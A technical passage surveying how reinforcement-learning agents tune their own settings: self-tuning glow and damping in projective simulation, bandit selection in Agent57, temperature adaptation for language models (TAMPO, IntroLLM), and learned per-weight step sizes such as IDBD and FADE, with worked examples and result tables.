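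The extra networks learn from an internal reward. The agent computes W, the plain sum of the rewards it collects from the environment during a time window (a fixed number of steps), and compares it with W from the previous window. The internal reward is +1 if W rose, −1 if it fell and 0 if it stayed the same. The agent applies this reward to the link that chose the setting for the latest window, but no link's weight can fall below 1. W is the outer objective here.

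The window has to be long enough to separate a good setting from a lucky one. Suppose that one value of k gives 90% success in the invasion game and another gives 91%. Over 120 steps, the better value collects more reward only about 60% of the time. Over 1,200 steps it does so about 79% of the time. The agent must also have time to learn its task under the new setting. Mautner and colleagues had found that learning time grows in proportion to the number of percepts and to the number of actions. The glow window is therefore

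30 × percepts × actions × 10,

where the 10 is the number of values on offer for k and the 30 is a constant that Makmal's team picked. The invasion game has two percepts and two actions, so its window is 30 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 1,200 steps. A maze of 6 by 9 squares with four possible moves needs up to 64,800.

The damping window is five times as long, or 6,000 steps in the invasion game. The damping network has to be slower because it reacts to drops in reward, and a poor choice of k also causes drops. If both networks acted at the same pace, the agent would repeatedly respond to its own experiments with k as if the environment had changed. Each of these errors would raise d, and even a moderate d quickly erases what the main network has learned. At d = 0.2, a link loses half its gains in about three steps. The longer window gives the agent time to find a workable range for k before d starts to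 change.

### Two rules for damping

The damping network's two actions are opposite rules for changing d, and the agent learns which one to follow. Makmal's team also tried having the network choose values of d directly, but found this much less efficient.

Both rules start from the normalised change in performance,

Δ = (W_new − W_old) / max(W_new, W_old),

and shift it slightly upwards with a constant C = 0.2:

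u = (Δ + C)/(1 + C).

The first rule, which the team calls natural, is

d ← (1 − |u|)d + (|u| − u)/2.

d moves a fraction |u| of the way to 1 if u is negative, or to 0 if u is positive. If d is 0 and the agent's reward falls by 80%, then Δ = −0.8, u = −0.6/1.2 = −0.5, and d rises to 0.5. The agent now forgets its old habits almost at once. If its reward then rises from 60 to 100 between two windows, Δ is +0.4, u is 0.5, and d halves to 0.25.

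The constant C keeps chance fluctuations from triggering forgetting. If performance falls by less than 20%, u stays positive and d continues to shrink. When performance is steady, u is 1/6 and d loses a sixth of its value in each window. At that pace, d takes about 18 windows, or 108,000 steps in the invasion game, to fall from 0.5 to 0.02. It falls faster while the agent is improving.

The opposite rule swaps the two directions. The agent forgets more when it does well and less when it does badly:

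d ← (1 − |u|)d + (|u| + u)/2.

This is a bad idea in nearly every task. Makmal's team included it to show that the agent can learn for itself how forgetting should respond to success. They also describe an unusual environment in which it might help. Small rewards first train the agent into a fixed habit, and then a very large reward arrives only if the agent has kept acting at random.

This flexibility is a serious drawback while the agent is still learning which rule to use. If d is 0.01 and performance is steady, using the opposite rule once raises d to 0.175. The agent then loses most of what it has learned within about ten steps.

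### Twenty reversals in the invasion game

In the first experiment, the attacker reversed the meaning of its symbols 20 times, once every 120,000 steps. The agent began with a random d and no preference among the ten values of k or between the two damping rules. Makmal's team averaged the results of 100 such agents and compared them with two simpler kinds. One kept random values of d and k throughout. The other adjusted d as the full agent did, but in every window it picked k at random from the ten values.

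The agents with fixed random settings blocked only about 60% of attacks. Those that adjusted d alone learned both of the attacker's rules to some extent, but when k was low they kept crediting the wrong moves. The full agents came close to perfect play under both rules. Their average k rose towards 1, the best value in a game where each reward depends only on the latest move, and the agents increasingly chose the natural rule for damping.

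After several reversals, d settled into the expected pattern, with a sharp rise at each reversal and a slow decline afterwards. The pattern was delayed partly because learning the right rule takes time. The constant C may also play a part. If a reversal cuts the agent's success to almost nothing, but the agent recovers within a fifth of a damping window (1,200 steps in this game), its total reward for that window falls by less than 20% and d does not rise. An agent whose d is still moderately high recovers faster than that, so it doesn't need extra forgetting. The sharp rises should begin only once d is so small that the agent is slow to lose its old habits.

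The reversals were also conveniently timed. Each phase lasted exactly 100 glow windows, or 20 damping windows, so if the windows started with the game, every reversal fell on the boundary between two windows. If changes came at irregular times, one could fall in the middle of a window and spread the drop in reward over two comparisons.

### Ships and mazes

The second experiment used the n-ship game and raised the number of ships from one to four. The phase with n ships lasted 350,000 × n steps. Makmal's team gave the natural damping rule a starting weight 100,000 times that of the opposite rule, so this time the agents did not have to learn which one to use. The full agents reached the best possible reward with every number of ships, and they shifted to lower values of k as ships were added. Agents that picked k at random did well with one ship, but with more they scored between the greedy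 strategy and the best one. Agents with fixed random settings did little better than random play.

In the third experiment, again with the natural rule built in, 10,000 agents went through three mazes in turn. In each maze the shortest path to a reward of 1 was 14 steps. The second maze had some walls in different places. The third had the original walls plus a distracting reward of 1/3, only 12 steps from the start. Reaching either reward ended the round. An agent that always took the small reward would need 3 × 12 = 36 steps to collect one unit of reward, compared with 14 for an agent that always took the large one.

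The choice between the two comes down to a single square. From there, one step down leads to the small reward, and three steps up lead to the large one. If the agent goes down, the reward arrives at once, while the link still glows fully, and the link gains 1/3. If it goes up, two more choices follow before the reward, and the link gains (1 − k)² × 1. The large reward wins only if

(1 − k)² > 1/3, that is, k < 1 − √(1/3) ≈ 0.42.

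Only four of the ten available values, 0.1 to 0.4, meet this condition. An agent that picks k at random does not meet it on average, because the mean of (1 − k)² over the ten values is 0.285, which is less than 1/3. For that agent, the step down gains more in the long run.

The results match this calculation. Agents with random k converged on the small reward and needed 36 steps per unit of reward. The full agents mostly chose k = 0.1 or 0.2 and needed about 16. The average would be 16 if 10 in 11 agents took the best path and the other one stayed greedy, though slightly roundabout routes could also produce it. In the first two mazes, any k between 0 and 1 was eventually good enough, and both kinds of agent found a shortest path, but the agents with random k took hundreds of thousands of steps longer.

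### How strong the evidence is

The method worked in three quite different tasks with the same constants (30, 5 and 0.2). The agents with random k differ from the full agents in only one respect, so the gap between 36 and 16 steps in the third maze is good evidence that the glow network learned something useful.

But random settings are easy to beat, since most values of d between 0 and 1 work very badly. A designer would choose more sensible settings, and Makmal's team did not include an agent with settings chosen this way. In the invasion game, an agent with k fixed at 1 and d fixed at 0.02 should block about 96% of attacks, by the calculation above, and recover from each reversal within a few hundred steps. Over phases of 120,000 steps, the reversals would hardly affect its average. The self-tuning agent can do a few percentage points better, but only after millions of steps, and a smaller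 fixed d would remove most of that difference.

Melnikov, Makmal and Briegel (2018) tuned k by hand for the basic maze in *Benchmarking projective simulation in navigation problems*. They switched damping off and tried 81 values between 0 and 0.4. The best values were between 0.20 and 0.25, and agents using them needed 14 to 14.5 steps after 500 trials. The comparison with the self-tuning agents is not exact, because the hand-tuned agents chose their moves with the softmax formula, which worked much better in this maze than the plain ratio of weights. Still, a rough search over ten values of k, with ten runs of 500 trials for each, would take 50,000 trials, while each of the first two mazes in the self-tuning experiment lasted a million.

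Melnikov and colleagues also found that the best k depends on how much time the agent has. With k = 0.1, the agent got down to 15.6 steps within 50 trials. With k = 0.24, it was slower at first but later reached 14.1. A glow window in this maze can last tens of thousands of steps, so the self-tuning agent cannot exploit such differences early on.

The case is also weaker because two of the three experiments start with the damping rule already in place. Only the invasion game, the simplest of the tasks, shows an agent learning everything from scratch. The ship and maze experiments show that the agent can learn k while a rule written by its designers sets d.

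The internal reward also has a flaw. It compares reward in two windows but doesn't account for why they differ. Suppose the agent has correctly settled on k = 1 in the invasion game when the attacker reverses its symbols. Reward falls, so the internal reward penalizes k = 1. In the next window reward rises as the agent recovers, so the internal reward favors whatever value the agent is now using, even if that value is slowing the recovery. With 100 glow windows between reversals, a few such mistakes do little harm. If the attacker reversed its symbols every three or four windows, they could outweigh the useful comparisons. This is one example of the general drawback of a slow second layer.

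A value also gets a positive reward only if the agent does better with it than in the previous window. When the agent uses the best k in two consecutive windows, the second result is better or worse only by chance. The network learns mainly when the agent switches between good and bad values, so it learns less as its choices improve.

### Later work still tunes by hand

Researchers using projective simulation since then have mostly returned to fixed settings. Melnikov and colleagues, who include three of the four people who built the self-tuning agent, write in their 2018 study that designers usually keep d and k constant. They add that learning these settings can benefit an agent but lengthens its learning time.

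Boyajian, Clausen and colleagues (2020), in *On the convergence of projective-simulation–based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes*, proved that a modified version of the model finds the best policy in tasks that divide into separate episodes. They set d to 0, because the tasks do not change, and divided each weight by the number of episodes in which the agent had used the link. In this version, 1 − k acts as the discount factor γ. The proof covers only discount factors up to 1/3, and so only values of k from 2/3 upwards, a limit that the team attributes to its method of proof. It therefore does not cover the third maze, which needs a k below 0.42 and is where the choice of k mattered most.

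Recent applications do not set the two rates automatically. *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (2025), which trains simulated particles to search for a target, treats both as hyperparameters. In *Emergence of Longitudinal Queues in Group Navigation*, Kong, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated swarm whose members learned to travel in a line. Their update rule includes glow but no damping.

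Sefrin, Radons and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments*, studied the kind of task for which Makmal's team designed the damping network. Their agents had to catch a moving target in a small grid, and the target switched to a new path once the agent had succeeded in four of its last five attempts. Sefrin's team compared an ordinary projective-simulation agent with one that uses a simulated quantum search to find successful sequences of moves. They fixed k at 0.05 and tried four values of d, with 100 runs for each. The table gives the average number of episodes the agents needed to meet the four-out-of-five standard.

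| Damping rate d | Ordinary agent, first path | Ordinary agent, second path | Ordinary agent, total | Quantum agent, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57.2 | 170.6 | 227.8 | 136.1 |
| 0.02 | 60.5 | 126.7 | 187.2 | 124.7 |
| 0.05 | 108.1 | 121.5 | 229.6 | 112.7 |
| 0.1 | 371.1 | 380.8 | 751.9 | 165.1 |

Less forgetting was better on the first path, and a moderate amount was better after the switch. The best overall rate was 0.02 for the ordinary agent and 0.05 for the quantum one, so a rate that suits one agent may not suit another in the same grid. An agent that raised d only after the switch might do better than any fixed rate in the table. But the ordinary agent finished both paths in fewer than 200 episodes at its best fixed setting. A damping network would not have made its first comparison by then, because the window formula has a factor of 300 for every pair of percept and action.

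## Choosing from a menu of settings in large agents

Each of the two small networks that set k and d in projective simulation had one percept and several actions. This made each network a multi-armed bandit, a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options, observes only that option's reward, and tries to maximize its total reward. Researchers have also used bandits to choose settings for agents built on large neural networks.

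The designer supplies a menu, such as five temperatures. The bandit picks one, the base level runs with it for an episode (one complete game or attempt), and the reward from that episode usually serves as the payoff. The bandit needs no derivative and no theory of how the setting works. It does have to balance exploration and exploitation, like any other agent. A common rule, known as UCB (for upper confidence bound), picks the option with the largest value of

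mean payoff + c√(ln n / N),

where N is the number of times the bandit has picked that option, n is the number of picks so far, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for options that the bandit has rarely tried.

### Why old payoffs must expire

UCB assumes that each option has a fixed average payoff, but a setting's average payoff shifts as the base level changes. Suppose a setting yielded 10 per episode over the first 1,000 episodes but now yields only 5, while another setting yields 8. Ignoring the bonus, a bandit that averages all past payoffs takes another 667 episodes to lower the first setting's average to 8, while one that averages only the latest 100 episodes takes 40.

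Old payoffs can also make the bandit undervalue a setting that is slow to produce good results. A high discount factor often does badly at first because long-range predictions take a long time to learn. In a full average, those poor early results lower the setting's estimated value for the rest of the run. In a sliding window, they drop out, N falls towards zero, and the growing bonus makes the bandit try the setting again.

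A short window makes the averages noisy, just as a high learning rate does for a running estimate. With 32 options, a window of 160 episodes contains five payoffs per option on average.

### Agent57

The best-known agent of this kind is DeepMind's Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020). It was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari 2600 games in a test set common at the time. Earlier agents did far better than people in about 50 of the games but often learned nothing in the others.

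Some of those games are hard because rewards are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent may need hundreds of actions to reach the first reward, so it has to explore persistently. *Skiing* is hard because the score arrives only at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the agent needs a very high discount factor.

Agent57 extends an earlier agent, Never Give Up, which adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57 learns 32 policies at once. Policy j maximises the game's reward plus wⱼ times the novelty bonus, where wⱼ ranges from 0 to 0.3, and uses its own discount factor γⱼ. The policy with w = 0 has a discount factor of 0.9999, so it looks about 10,000 steps ahead. The most exploratory policy has a discount factor of 0.99, so it looks about 100 steps ahead. Exploratory policies can use a shorter horizon because novelty bonuses arrive much more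 often than points. All 32 policies share the same networks, which take the number j as an input.

Never Give Up chose among its policies at random. Agent57 gives each of its 256 copies of the game a separate bandit, which picks a policy at the start of each episode and uses it throughout. The bandit scores policies by the outer objective, which is the undiscounted sum of the game's own rewards. This keeps a policy from scoring well merely because it has a high discount factor or collects many novelty bonuses.

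The bandit uses a window of 160 episodes (the paper's list of settings gives 90). Half the time it picks a policy at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest mean payoff plus √(1/N), where N is the number of times the policy was used in the window. This bonus is at most 1 for any policy used in the window, so unless the payoffs are rescaled, it has little effect in a game with scores in the thousands, and most of the exploration comes from the random picks.

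The bandit's choices affect both how the agent plays and what it learns. A policy the bandit picks more often supplies more of the training data, so more of the networks' capacity goes to it.

### What the bandit added

The table scales scores so that random play is 0% and the human benchmark is 100%. The capped mean counts every score above 100% as 100%, so it measures how well an agent avoids falling below the human benchmark. R2D2 is an earlier DeepMind agent without a novelty bonus, so the bandit in that comparison chose only the discount factor. MuZero, also from DeepMind, plans ahead with a learned model of the game.

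| Agent | Games above human level | Capped mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 57 | 100.0% | 1,933% |
| R2D2 with a bandit | 54 | 96.9% | 2,358% |
| R2D2 without a bandit | 52 | 94.2% | 1,458% |
| Never Give Up | 51 | 95.1% | 1,360% |
| MuZero | 51 | 89.9% | 2,382% |

The two versions of R2D2 in the table use the same training loss, but the median was more than 50% higher for the version with a bandit. On ten especially hard games, its capped mean was nearly 20 points higher. But that version also learned several policies with different discount factors. Comparing it with an agent that chose among those policies at random would have shown how much of the gain came from the bandit's choices.

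*Skiing* gives the clearest evidence for adapting the discount factor to the game. With γ fixed at 0.9999, R2D2 scored −4,596, close to the human score of −4,337. Using the same value in every game made training very unstable and lowered overall results. The bandit can use 0.9999 only in games where it helps.

Results in individual games were mixed. In *Skiing*, Never Give Up with separate networks for game rewards and novelty bonuses scored −19,818, worse than random play, while a similar agent with the bandit scored −4,279. But average scores were lower with the bandit in *Solaris* (17,254, compared with 44,771 without it) and *Montezuma's Revenge* (7,967, compared with 11,540). All four scores in these two games are above human level, so the drops do not reduce the capped mean.

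The bandit also depends on a base level that can learn every policy on the menu. In *Surround*, Never Give Up scored −7.6 with a bandit but without separate networks, not far above the −10 of random play. It scored 9.8 with separate networks and no bandit, close to the maximum of 10.

Agent57 settled on a high discount factor early in *Skiing*, and used a high novelty weight and a low discount factor throughout *Hero*. In several other games, including *Beam Rider* and *Gravitar*, it began with exploratory policies that had low discount factors and later moved to less exploratory ones with higher discount factors. These shifts are consistent with the idea that the best setting changes during training, but Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues did not confirm it by comparing the agent with the best single policy for each game.

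Agent57 passed human level in 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for *Skiing*, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames per second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presented a more efficient successor called MEME. In *Alien*, where the human score is 7,128, MEME scored 41,049 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 3,094 after a billion.

### Choosing behaviour that helps the agent learn

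An exploratory episode can score badly and still teach the agent a lot, so the reward from an episode is an imperfect measure of a setting's value. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress*, whose work inspired Agent57's bandit, proposed a better target. They define the learning progress from an episode as

V(θ + Δθ) − V(θ),

where Δθ is the change that the base level makes to its parameters after learning from the episode, and V is the average value of the starting state under the resulting policy. Measuring this directly would require a fresh test of the agent after every update. Schaul's team therefore used the episode's reward as a stand-in, arguing that a few high-scoring episodes often come before a lasting improvement.

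They tested the episode's reward as a stand-in for learning progress in a gridworld with 96 states, where they could calculate learning progress exactly. When the agent learned as it went, a bandit that received the true learning progress came close to the best fixed setting. A bandit that received only the episode's reward did less well, so the stand-in loses useful information, at least in this simple world.

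Their bandit doesn't try to find a single best option. It favours each option according to how often its recent payoffs reached the recent average:

preference = (½ + successes)/(1 + tries).

Suppose one temperature has reached the average in 6 of 9 tries, another in 1 of 9, and the bandit hasn't tried a third. The bandit's preferences for them are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.5, so it picks them with probabilities of 50%, 12% and 38%. This spread suits an agent that can learn from several kinds of experience.

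The window grows by one episode at a time, but shrinks by up to 2% whenever a slightly shorter window would have predicted the latest payoff better. To handle several settings at once, the team gave each setting its own bandit. For three settings with three, four and five possible values, the bandits then have 12 options to learn about in total, instead of 60 combinations.

On 15 Atari games, the best fixed value differed from game to game, and results from the first 10% of a run poorly predicted which value would do best. The bandit did about as well as one of the best fixed values. When the menu included harmful values, choosing at random hurt performance badly in most cases, but the bandit soon learned to avoid them.

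Across all 57 games, however, the bandit reached a median of 113% of human level and a fixed setting common in the literature reached 118%, a difference within the margin of error. The bandit's main benefit was that it removed the need to know a good default setting in advance, which matters most for tasks where nobody has found one yet.

### A distribution over temperatures for a language model

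A language model samples each token from a softmax over its scores for the possible next tokens, with a sampling temperature T. Changing T changes the sampled text directly, whereas entropy targets work through the training objective.

*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAMPO, a method that scores every temperature T on a menu using answers the model has already produced. A bandit choosing from the menu would learn about only one temperature at a time, and generating answers at all of them would take a lot of compute.

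TAMPO relies on the fact that each answer is most probable at a particular temperature. Suppose that at each of ten steps, a model at T = 1 gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%. An answer with nine likely tokens and one unlikely one is most probable at T ≈ 0.63, while an answer with seven likely tokens and three unlikely ones is most probable at T ≈ 1.64. TAMPO calculates these probabilities from the scores for the existing text alone, so it generates no extra answers.

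The model answers each training problem eight times. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation. TAMPO then updates its distribution over temperatures in four steps:

1. For each answer, it calculates the likelihood at every temperature on the menu and normalises the results into weights that add up to 1. The least likely temperatures can get a weight of exactly 0.
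2. It multiplies the weights by the answer's advantage and averages the results over all answers.
3. It blends these averages into a running score for each temperature, with a weight of 0.05 on the new evidence.
4. It subtracts the lowest score from all the scores and rescales them into probabilities.

Take two answers and three temperatures. The first answer has an advantage of +1 and weights of (0.7, 0.3, 0), and the second has −1 and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The averages are

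½ × (0.7 − 0, 0.3 − 0.4, 0 − 0.6) = (0.35, −0.05, −0.30).

Without smoothing, subtracting the lowest score leaves (0.65, 0.25, 0). Dividing by the total of 0.90 gives probabilities of about 0.72, 0.28 and 0.

The last step does not account for how far apart the averages are. Averages a hundred times smaller would give the same three probabilities, so when the evidence is weak, chance can decide which temperature gets a probability of 0. The smoothing limits this problem. A temperature at 0 can also regain probability, because TAMPO keeps scoring it on answers sampled at other temperatures.

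TAMPO then samples only from the smallest set of top-ranked temperatures whose combined probability exceeds 0.7. In the example, the first temperature's probability already exceeds 0.7, so the model would certainly use it in the next step.

### Past successes and useful exploration

TAMPO rewards temperatures that fit past successes. The advantages in a group add up to 0, and so do the scores of all the temperatures. A temperature gains only if good answers fit it better than bad ones do. Its score does not depend on whether the model learned anything new from those answers, so a high score does not show that the temperature led to useful exploration.

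The difference matters most for problems that the model almost never solves. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, all eight answers fail in 99.2% of groups. Every advantage in such a group is 0, so TAMPO learns nothing from it. A temperature that tripled the success rate would be very valuable for such a problem, but 97.6% of groups would still have no successes.

TAMPO responds strongly to a rare success. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.6, compared with −0.4 for each of the others. If that answer contains many unlikely tokens, high temperatures gain a lot. But if the model's typical answers are already the good ones, the rule favours low temperatures, even if a different approach would eventually work better. Like Schaul's bandit, TAMPO relies on a stand-in for learning progress.

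Dang and colleagues gave TAMPO ten temperatures to choose from, ranging from 0.6 to 1.5, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 200 steps. After 20 steps at a fixed temperature of 1.0, TAMPO favoured about 1.3 and then gradually moved lower, rather than simply lowering the temperature as far as it could.

The table gives average results on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training temperature | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of eight |
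|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 42.0% | 60.8% |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 41.6% | 61.1% |
| Fixed at 1.5 | 42.6% | 62.1% |
| Rising from 0.9 to 1.5 | 42.8% | 59.7% |
| TAMPO | 44.5% | 63.8% |

Training took about as long with TAMPO as without it. A different model scored 76.1% on a test of common-sense reasoning when trained with TAMPO, and 75.1% with ordinary training.

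These gains are small, and more than half of the 1.9-point lead over the best fixed temperature comes from one benchmark, Minerva. TAMPO removes the need to search for a temperature, but it adds settings that affect the results at least as much. With a smoothing weight of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the average fell to 41.6%, no better than the worst fixed temperature. When the method always took the top-ranked temperature, the average was 40.9%, below every fixed temperature.

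### A different temperature for each token

A single temperature for a whole answer treats every token alike. In *Let It Calm*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argued that randomness is most useful near the start, where a few tokens can set the direction of the whole solution. Their fixed schedule starts each answer at a temperature of about 1.2 and lowers it as the text gets longer. The temperature falls more slowly as training goes on and answers grow.

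In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) let the model learn when to vary the temperature. Their method, IntroLLM, adds a small network that reads the language model's hidden state, the internal activity from which it computes its next token. Before each token, this network decides whether to change the temperature and, if so, draws a new value between 0.6 and 1.5. Training treats these decisions as actions, so temperature choices in successful answers become more likely. Training alternates between updating the temperature network and updating the language model.

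Zhou's team compared the methods on two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the table, the average success rate covers six mathematics benchmarks, and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts covers three.

| Method | 1.7B, average | 1.7B, at least once | 4B, average | 4B, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.7% | 57.7% | 37.6% | 68.0% |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 28.9% | 56.1% | 38.5% | 68.4% |
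| Fixed at 1.2 | 29.4% | 59.6% | 39.6% | 68.2% |
| Falling within each answer | 29.4% | 59.7% | 39.7% | 68.8% |
| TAMPO | 28.3% | 59.4% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| IntroLLM | 30.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 73.5% |

IntroLLM did best in every column. On both models, TAMPO had a lower average success rate than a fixed temperature of 1.2, so its advantage in the original experiments did not carry over to these models and training problems. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, who may have tuned TAMPO less carefully than their own method.

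The temperatures that IntroLLM learned fell on average over the course of an answer, much as in the fixed schedule. They rose at words such as "assume" and "consider", where an argument can change direction, and fell during calculations. They were also higher for harder problems.

Changing the temperature more often did not always improve results. On three benchmarks, the larger model averaged 50.8% with IntroLLM, 49.4% when the network chose one temperature for the whole answer, and 47.9% when it had to draw a new one for every token. Zhou's team attributes the last result to the extra randomness of constant changes. IntroLLM increased the smaller model's training time from 3 hours 5 minutes to 3 hours 29 minutes.

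IntroLLM's temperature network works more like part of the policy than a separate meta-level, because it learns from the same reward as the model and acts at every token. It therefore shares TAMPO's weakness of crediting a temperature for the success of the current answer but not for what the model learns from that answer.

### Choosing among whole agents

The methods so far evaluate settings that mostly affect behaviour. A learning rate is harder to evaluate this way because an option that is far too large can damage the shared parameters. The options tried after it will then get poor payoffs because of that damage.

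*Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025) avoids this by giving each setting its own agent. A selector picks one agent per episode, and only that agent acts and learns. The reward from picking a given agent still changes over time, because the agent improves with training.

Their preferred selector, D³RB, works with regret, the total reward that an agent has missed compared with the best possible policy. For many learning algorithms, regret after n episodes grows roughly as d√n, where a smaller d means a better learner. The selector keeps an estimate d̂ for each agent and always picks the agent with the smallest

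d̂√n.

Every estimate d̂ starts low. If an agent's average reward is so far below another's that neither chance nor its current d̂ can explain the gap, the selector doubles that agent's d̂. The agent then has to wait until the others have had many more turns. An agent's share of the episodes ends up roughly proportional to 1/d², so if one agent has d = 1 and another has d = 2, the better agent, with d = 1, gets about 80%.

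This selector comes with a guarantee. With high probability, its total regret over T episodes is at most of the order of

d*M√T + d*²√(MT),

where M is the number of agents and d* belongs to the best of them. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, if d* stays bounded. But the first term is proportional to M, so long menus are expensive.

Afshar and Pacchiano tested six selectors on three simulated robot tasks, with five agents whose learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.000001. D³RB and a closely related method did best. Ordinary UCB led at first but then stopped improving because it kept choosing an agent that had been best early in training. A sliding window is meant to prevent this, but the experiment did not include a windowed version of UCB. Each result is an average over only three runs.

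Training separate agents wastes a lot of experience. In another experiment, the selector chose among three network designs in four Atari games. It assigned between 41% and 58% of the episodes to the best design, so about half of the training went to agents that the designers would later discard. Agent57's 32 policies share their networks and data, which makes a much longer menu practical.

### A meta-level that observes the learner

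A bandit receives payoffs but no information about the state of the base level. It also evaluates each choice only by the payoff that follows it, while a learning rate can have effects that appear much later. *Reinforcement Teaching* (Muslimani, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a simple problem in which a learner follows noisy slopes downhill. Choosing the step size that minimizes error after the next step can lead to a much higher final error. Small steps quickly reduce the effect of noise in steep directions, but the learner then makes little progress in shallow ones.

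Their alternative is a second reinforcement-learning agent, the teacher, which adjusts the learning process of the first, the student. Another network condenses a sample of the student's inputs and outputs into a short description for the teacher, because a large network has too many parameters for the teacher to process directly. The teacher can therefore respond to the student's progress without waiting for the payoffs to change.

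The teacher loses 1 point for every step until the student reaches a target level of performance, and its reward also includes the change in the student's performance after each action. Over a run, these changes add up to the final performance minus the initial one. They make the teacher learn faster without changing which way of teaching is best. Each change is again a measure of learning progress, but here the team obtains it by testing the student.

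In the step-size experiments, the students were classifiers learning from artificial data, and the teacher could change the step size after every update. The teacher did better than the best constant step size for Adam, a standard training algorithm, but teachers that used other descriptions of the student did not. The teacher's learned policy also worked for new network designs and datasets. For reinforcement-learning students, the teacher chose practice tasks instead of step sizes. In a maze, it started the student near the goal and moved the starting point further away as the student improved.

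The main drawback is how much training the teacher itself needs. Each of its episodes is a complete training run for a student, so it needs many students before it becomes useful. An agent that nobody can restart could benefit from such a teacher only if the teacher had already learned on other agents.

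## Differentiating through the learning update

Bandits and teachers have to try a setting to find out how well it works. Differentiating the learner's update is often more direct. The settings appear in the update formula, so its derivative with respect to a setting shows how a slightly different value would have changed the result. One further observation then indicates whether that change would have helped.

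Take an estimate w that starts at 0, a learning rate α of 0.1 and an observed target of 1. The update moves w to 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1. For any α it would move w to α, so a larger α would have left w higher. If the next target is 1 again, the squared error is (1 − α)², and its derivative with respect to α is

−2(1 − α) = −1.8.

The error shrinks as α grows, so α should rise. If the next target is −0.5 instead, the squared error is (−0.5 − α)² and its derivative is 2(0.5 + α) = +1.2, so α should fall.

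Both derivatives equal −2 times the product of two successive errors, which are 1 and 0.9 in the first case and 1 and −0.6 in the second. If the errors have the same sign, the first correction was too small, and if they have opposite signs, it was too large. The learning rate would therefore rise when a running estimate lags behind a change in the environment.

The second target must be new. If the meta-level reused the update's target to measure the error, the derivative would be negative for every α below 1. The learning rate would rise to 1, and the estimate would copy each observation, including its noise.

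### A learning rate for every weight

Sutton's 1992 rule, IDBD (incremental delta-bar-delta), extends this idea to a learner with many inputs. The learner predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and each weight has its own learning rate αᵢ. After each prediction, the learner observes the error δ and makes three updates:

log αᵢ ← log αᵢ + μδxᵢhᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢδxᵢ

hᵢ ← (1 − αᵢxᵢ²)hᵢ + αᵢδxᵢ

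Here μ is a small step size, and hᵢ is a decaying sum of the weight's recent corrections that approximates the derivative of wᵢ with respect to log αᵢ. If the factor in brackets is negative, the rule uses 0. The learning rate rises when the latest correction is in the same direction as the recent ones. Updating the logarithm of the rate keeps the rate positive.

In the example, h is 0.1 after the first step. If the next target is 1, log α rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × μ = 0.09μ, and if it is −0.5, log α falls by 0.06μ. With α = 0.1 and an input of 1, a correction loses half its weight in h after about seven steps, because later corrections gradually overwrite its effect on w.

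*Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) tests IDBD on a problem that suits it well. The learner receives 20 random inputs, but only five affect the target, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Every 20 steps, one of those five weights changes sign. Without added noise, always predicting 0 would give a mean squared error of 5. The best single learning rate gave 3.63, and IDBD gave 1.49. A shared rate must be high enough to follow the sign changes, but then it also adds noise to the 15 weights that should stay at 0. IDBD drives the learning rates for those 15 weights towards zero.

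The same derivation can set how fast each weight forgets. Ramesh and colleagues let each weight lose a fraction fᵢ of its size at every step:

wᵢ ← (1 − fᵢ)wᵢ + αδxᵢ.

The fraction fᵢ works much like the damping rate in projective simulation. The FADE method learned to reduce the irrelevant weights by about 90% per step and the relevant ones by 2%. The error was 1.65 with FADE alone and 1.25 with FADE and IDBD together.

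The gains were less clear in a neural network, where the team applied FADE only to the last layer. The network classified handwritten characters into 47 classes, and the team reshuffled the labels every 2,500 images. FADE reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for the best earlier method. But a fixed f of about 0.001 on the last layer alone reached 80.1%, so most of the improvement came from restricting the forgetting to that layer. Learning f helped much more when its starting value was poor. When f started at 0.00001, learning it raised accuracy from 53.1% to 75.0%.

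Applying the same formulas to every layer lowered accuracy to 53.5%. The derivation assumes the prediction is a plain weighted sum, which is true of the last layer but not of the network as a whole.

### Learned step sizes for agents

These tests used streams of examples with known answers, whereas in temporal-difference learning the target includes the learner's own estimate of the next state's value. *TIDBD* (2018) extended IDBD to this case. *Swift-Sarsa* (Javed and Sutton, 2025) extended the approach to an agent that chooses actions.

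Learning rates that are reasonable individually can be too large in combination. Suppose 3,000 inputs are active at once, each with a value of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001. One update then changes the prediction by 3,000 × 0.001 = 3 times the error, which overshoots badly. Swift-Sarsa scales the update down when this total exceeds a limit, and it also lowers the learning rates of the active inputs.

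Javed and Sutton tested the agent on a task with up to 60,000 on-off inputs. Two of them indicated which action would earn a reward four to six steps later, and the rest were noise. Over 300,000 steps, the agent came close to the best possible average reward for a wide range of starting values. Adjusting the learning rates faster improved the results, and adding more noise inputs made them worse. The agent's value estimates are plain weighted sums, so the result does not show that the method would work in a deep network.

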